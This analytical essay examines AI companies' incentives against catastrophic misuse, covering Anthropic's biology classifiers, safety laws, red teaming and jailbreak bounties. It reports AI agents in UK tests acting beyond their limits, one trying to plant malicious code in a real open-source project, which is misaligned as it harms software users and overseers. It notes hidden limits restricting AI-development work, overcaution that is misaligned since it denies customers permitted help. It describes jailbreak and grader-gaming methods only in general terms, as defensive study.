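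Some of this pressure concerns more than everyday abuse. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to AI security incidents that the public had not known about. Still, consumer law mainly protects a company's customers, and most victims of a catastrophic attack would not be customers. Ordinary complaints can also cost a company more when they come at a bad time. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over users' safety just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

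### What Claude Fable 5 cost its users

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is good evidence against the incentive argument. The company restricted legitimate biology work to prevent an attack that nobody had carried out, even though this made the model somewhat less useful to its customers.

Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Classifiers check each request and any files and search results that the model reads. If they flag the material as biology, a less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The fallback model was Opus 4.8 at launch and is now Opus 5. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up this switch themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

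Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said it was going further because it was worried about well-funded attackers and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, the models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

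Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the classifiers, which also covered hacking and attempts to copy the model. But for people who work in biology, most requests went to the weaker model. Even questions about symptoms or laboratory results could trigger the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several independent groups that compare AI models could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some questions or passed them to Opus.

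Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to slow attackers' learning by making it more expensive to probe the safeguards, but honest customers whose requests are blocked also pay it.

Anthropic defended the broad block by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, but it also had a commercial reason. By its own account, waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all biology let it start selling the model sooner to programmers, lawyers and other customers. The choice shows that Anthropic would give up some biology customers to reduce a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have given up the launch.

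Customers can also push back against safeguards. Soon after the release, they discovered that Fable 5 had hidden limits on helping people develop advanced AI models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make those limits visible. That dispute was not about biology, but it shows that a restriction can itself quickly embarrass the company that imposed it.

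In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology block. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier allows, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model, Opus 5, about 85% less often. Health questions and classroom biology mostly stayed with Fable 5, while dual-use research still went to Opus 5.

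The change was probably sensible, since few people asking about a blood test want to build a weapon. It also shows why companies feel pressure to reduce false alarms. Blocked doctors can complain, and Anthropic could report the improvement as a percentage. Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how many dangerous requests got through before or after the change. A company that keeps adjusting a safeguard in response to complaints will hear a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about misses.

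So far that pressure has not led Anthropic to remove the safeguard. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the company kept strong biology protections on the public version and invited biomedical organisations to apply for the other version. Vetted access could help the company win back some of the customers it lost.

In tests of other models, AISI's experts also found that the safeguards they compared were far harder to break for biological misuse than for other harmful content. Companies that cared only about visible abuse would have had little reason to make their defences against biological misuse stronger.

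### Safety frameworks and legal duties

One reason for the difference is that several developers have already published plans for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each describes dangerous abilities to test for and links them to stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for instance, concentrates on biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

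Under such a framework, a company starts spending on biological safeguards when a test shows that its model could help an attacker, even if the company has never caught one. This spending therefore does not depend on experience with scams. Newman and colleagues modelled this kind of cautious planning in their forest, where the planner gives extra weight to the worst fires.

But companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so competitors with weaker safeguards can put pressure on a careful company.

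California and the European Union have turned parts of this voluntary system into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It mostly lets companies choose their own safeguards, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

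The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. By signing its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act are mandatory. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

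The same Act now also bans "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It also covers systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the regulation that added the ban also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The contrast suggests that legislators also respond to scandals, although the postponed rules are not about mass death.

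The maximum fines are another sign of this. The last column shows the maximum under each law for a company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue.

| Law | Harm | Maximum fine | For this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content, including abuse images | 10% of revenue | $1 billion |
| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Sexual images without consent | 7% of revenue | $700 million |
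| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Large-scale risks, including biological weapons | 3% of revenue | $300 million |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

A company that looked only at this table would worry about images first. The catastrophic-risk laws still have some force because they require companies to make public promises that regulators, employees and journalists can hold them to. But they do not guarantee good safeguards. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code in 2025, and a year later FAR.AI's testers could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply.

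Governments can also make a dangerous ability costly for a company much faster than these laws do. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch. The models returned on 1 July. Losing its best products for almost three weeks gives a company a strong reason to satisfy officials who worry about catastrophic misuse, although those officials may change their demands.

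### Publicity and shared tools

Publishing a dramatic case can also earn a company credit for work that outsiders would otherwise not see. When Anthropic disclosed its five biological cases, governments, customers and possible recruits learned that it looks for such research. The disclosure also advertised how capable its models are, which is one reason some people distrusted the disclosure. A disclosure can be true even if the company had a selfish motive for making it, and if good publicity leads companies to fund biological investigators, that weakens the argument that their incentives favor stopping visible abuse first.

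However, companies get more publicity for a good story than for a dangerous case. Catching a foreign spy makes a better headline than changing a classifier to block a whole class of questions. A company that finds nothing because it never looks may also seem safer than one that publishes its failures. The FTC's demands could make this worse, since a company that expects investigators to read its incident records has a reason to write fewer of them. Mandatory reporting to a regulator reduces the advantage of disclosing less if it applies to every large developer.

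Even a company that cares only about visible abuse may end up buying much of what it needs against rare attackers. In the invented example, the catastrophe programme cost $20 million and saved the company only $5 million. Suppose $16 million of that cost pays for account checks, reviewers and computers the company already has from its work on scams. The programme then costs an extra $4 million and is worth doing on purely selfish grounds.

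How much of their work on visible abuse companies can reuse against catastrophic misuse depends on the kind of abuse. X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, which attaches a payment record to each image. That record could also help investigators who suspect a subscriber of something worse. Blocking nude images in certain countries wouldn't help them in this way. Work on images also doesn't provide biologists or the examples needed to train a biology classifier.

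At Anthropic, fear of a catastrophe has sometimes led to better defences against minor misuse, the reverse of what the inoculation argument describes. The company had long used classifiers against a narrow set of biological-weapons questions, and Fable 5's classifiers extended that work to hacking and copying. Anthropic also began keeping all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers, so that it could detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Those records will mostly help it catch ordinary criminals, who far outnumber people attempting a catastrophe.

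## Whether red teaming and bounties can replace real incidents

In January 2025, 20 months before it published its five biological cases, Anthropic described classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had trained them largely on practice attacks generated by language models. If practice attacks teach a developer as much as real ones, premise 7 of the inoculation argument is false, and defenders can learn without anyone being harmed.

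### How practice produces examples

Developers get practice attacks mainly from red teaming, jailbreak bounties and synthetic data. In red teaming, a tester writes a request meant to get past a model's safeguards, and a reviewer or another model judges whether the answer is harmful. Each successful attack becomes an example of what a classifier should block. A jailbreak bounty pays outsiders for jailbreaks they report to the developer. For synthetic data, a language model writes the attacks, often from a description of what the developer wants to forbid, so most of them need no human labelling.

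A developer can also use adversarial training, which teaches the main model to refuse the attacks. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers still routinely devise new attacks that work. It cites a study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers and other outsiders, so practice attacks can supply plenty of examples.

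### Anthropic's classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules for chemical weapons, for instance, forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry. A language model that had not learned to refuse wrote requests to fit each rule, then answered them. The researchers used software to translate and paraphrase this material and combine it with known jailbreaks, and had a model write further attacks. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers, and added harmless conversations to the training data so that the classifiers would not block too much.

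With this method, a developer can write a new rule and generate new examples to prepare for a kind of misuse that nobody has yet attempted. But the method probably still draws partly on everyday misuse, since some well-known jailbreaks, such as "Do Anything Now", spread among ordinary users.

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a private bounty through the bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

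The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. A later version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques that were not in its training data, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. This result is good evidence that training on synthetic attacks can help a classifier block unfamiliar ones, although Anthropic built both the classifier and the test.

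The public did better against the classifiers than the private testers had. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an open challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, and another used a nearly universal one. The private testers had faced a prototype whose extreme caution probably made it harder to break than a version people would want to use.

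Flaws that testers found led to a better design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Attackers could exploit a system in which one classifier reads the request and another reads only the answer. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they added a first check that needs little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the combined classifier. In the final version, the first check uses the main model's internal activity and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

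The table compares the four designs. A flaw counts as serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
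| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| With a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is impressive, but the evidence that the final version is the most robust is weak. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 flaws on average, so finding only one in the final version could be luck. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty broke the third design with universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

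Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. To see how much reassurance this gives, suppose that testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is:

P = e^(−rT)

With T at 1,736, P is 5% when r is about one jailbreak per 580 hours. The result is therefore strong evidence only against rates faster than that. Ten equally skilled attackers working full time would work a combined 580 hours in a week and a half. But they would have to avoid bans, whereas the testers could keep trying after the classifiers blocked them.

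### OpenAI's bounties and government testers

OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited experts to find one prompt that would defeat a ten-level challenge on ChatGPT Agent. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but cut the questions to five.

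In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). The announcement gives no results, and testers must sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy keeps working jailbreaks away from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the safeguards hold. The larger reward could mean jailbreaks have become harder to find, or just that OpenAI now considers them more dangerous.

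Even when results are public, people can disagree about what they mean. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, according to Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*. Within days of the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

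The following month, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. On the last measure, a public jailbreak gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted tester keeps confidential can get zero. This is an advantage of bounties, because a jailbreak reported privately is less dangerous than the same one already circulating among criminals when the developer learns of it.

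Government experts usually get further than bounty hunters. The time the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to jailbreak leading systems for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, explains that the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required a new jailbreak. Attack methods are improving too. In February 2026, the institute's researchers introduced an automated technique for breaking even the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

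AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested several early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. According to Anthropic, they found weaknesses both before and after release. Testing before release therefore missed some flaws, but the two agencies found them later without anyone having to cause harm.

### Project Glasswing

Practice can also prepare defenders outside the AI company. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public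 with safeguards against hacking. By then, the partners had learned what such a model could do from their own testing, without waiting for criminals to use one.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and only 97 (about 6%) were confirmed fixed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, so this figure alone does not show that the maintainers were unusually slow. Anthropic has since said that it will shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them.

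The evidence for the project's success also comes mostly from Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move", disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of findings after five months and found many discrepancies, but agreed that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws.

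Glasswing is good evidence that a head start can replace some learning from real attacks, but this is easier in software than in biology. A software company can test a fix on its own computers and send it to customers overnight. A laboratory that learns of a dangerous way to alter a virus may need months or years to develop a vaccine, and publishing what it learned could help an attacker.

### Practice and real incidents compared

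The two sources of learning have different strengths.

| | Practice attacks | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks not yet seen in the wild | Any that testers or models can think of | None |
| Motive and resources | Usually a reward, fixed questions and limited time | Real goals, and sometimes stolen accounts or a state's budget |
| Speed | Thousands of examples in days, even before release | Only after somebody misuses the model and gets noticed |
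| Cost in harm | Usually none, apart from accidents | Often money, privacy or safety, unless a safeguard stops the attempt |
| Knowledge of the attackers | Very little | Their tools, targets and suppliers, and sometimes their employers |

Practice has a clear advantage over real incidents in coverage, which matters most for catastrophic misuse. Researchers can even measure uplift safely. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus when they used leading AI models instead of the internet alone. A real incident could not provide this comparison, because researchers cannot assign attackers to groups or supervise them.

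Developers also cannot safely learn from real incidents whether a jailbreak is good enough for a mass-casualty attack. They would learn this from a successful attack only after people had died, and if they blocked the attempt, they would not find out whether the plan would have worked. They can instead test how much a jailbroken model reveals when it answers carefully chosen questions. In Anthropic's bounties, language models graded the answers by comparing them with those of an unprotected model.

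But practice attacks can be less varied than their number suggests. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the published examples of one well-known attack all repeated the same harmful request with small changes. They had to build 850 examples with different requests to test whether detectors recognised the attack itself. A developer that generates a million examples from a narrow idea of what attackers want could be as badly prepared as one that has seen only scams.

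Testers' motives also affect what they find. In Anthropic's private bounty, the most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others got long, rambling answers that contained enough of the expected phrases. Both methods could earn money, but neither would be much use to someone who needed correct instructions. The testers also had little reason to improve a jailbreak once it qualified for the full reward.

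The bounties mostly test protection against novices, who cannot check the model's answers or fill in missing steps. Suppose a novice needs detailed answers to ten questions and has a 60% chance of getting each, roughly the best tester's success rate. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An expert who already knows seven of the answers needs only three, and the chance rises to about 22%. The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases were experts, so a test that shows good protection against novices is much weaker evidence of protection against people like them.

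Practice is usually faster and cheaper than studying real incidents. The public challenge attracted 339 participants in about a week, whereas Anthropic needed a year to collect the 832 cases in its study of malicious hackers. Rewards for the private and public tests totaled $150,000, far less than many individual fraud victims have lost. That total excludes staff and computing costs, but a company also has to pay investigators to study real incidents.

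Testing can itself go wrong. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 test runs in which AI agents had internet access and no filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI has since changed its security arrangements. Tests of dangerous abilities need some of the same containment as experiments with dangerous germs.

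Red teaming and bounties reveal least about the attackers themselves. Bounty hunters use accounts the developer has approved, so they do not need stolen keys, false identities or the reseller networks that supplied several of the virologists. They also have no employer whose habits might give them away, and no reason to split a project among several companies' models. Guru and colleagues could study these choices only because real hackers had made them.

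AI developers can also learn things from real hackers that the hackers' victims cannot. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, to build malware and other tools before they enter a victim's network. The victim's security team sees only the finished tool, but the AI developer may see the attacker asking for it and can use that knowledge to design more realistic exercises.

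Developers could also practise against some of this by paying testers to buy covert access from resellers, open accounts with invented identities, or spread one project over many accounts, and then checking whether investigators notice. Unlike jailbreak bounties, these exercises would test the account checks that might stop a rare attacker. But somebody first has to know that the resellers exist and how they work, and that knowledge came from real misuse.

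Premise 7 is therefore mostly false for the content of dangerous requests. Anthropic improved its weapons classifiers through written rules, synthetic attacks and paid testers, and it would not have learned the same things from a large number of scams. The premise holds better for how attackers get access, hide and organise their work. But developers need only enough real cases to discover each method, and can then rehearse it as often as they like. After many scams through the same reseller, one more harms another victim, but developers probably learn very little from it that they could not learn from an exercise.
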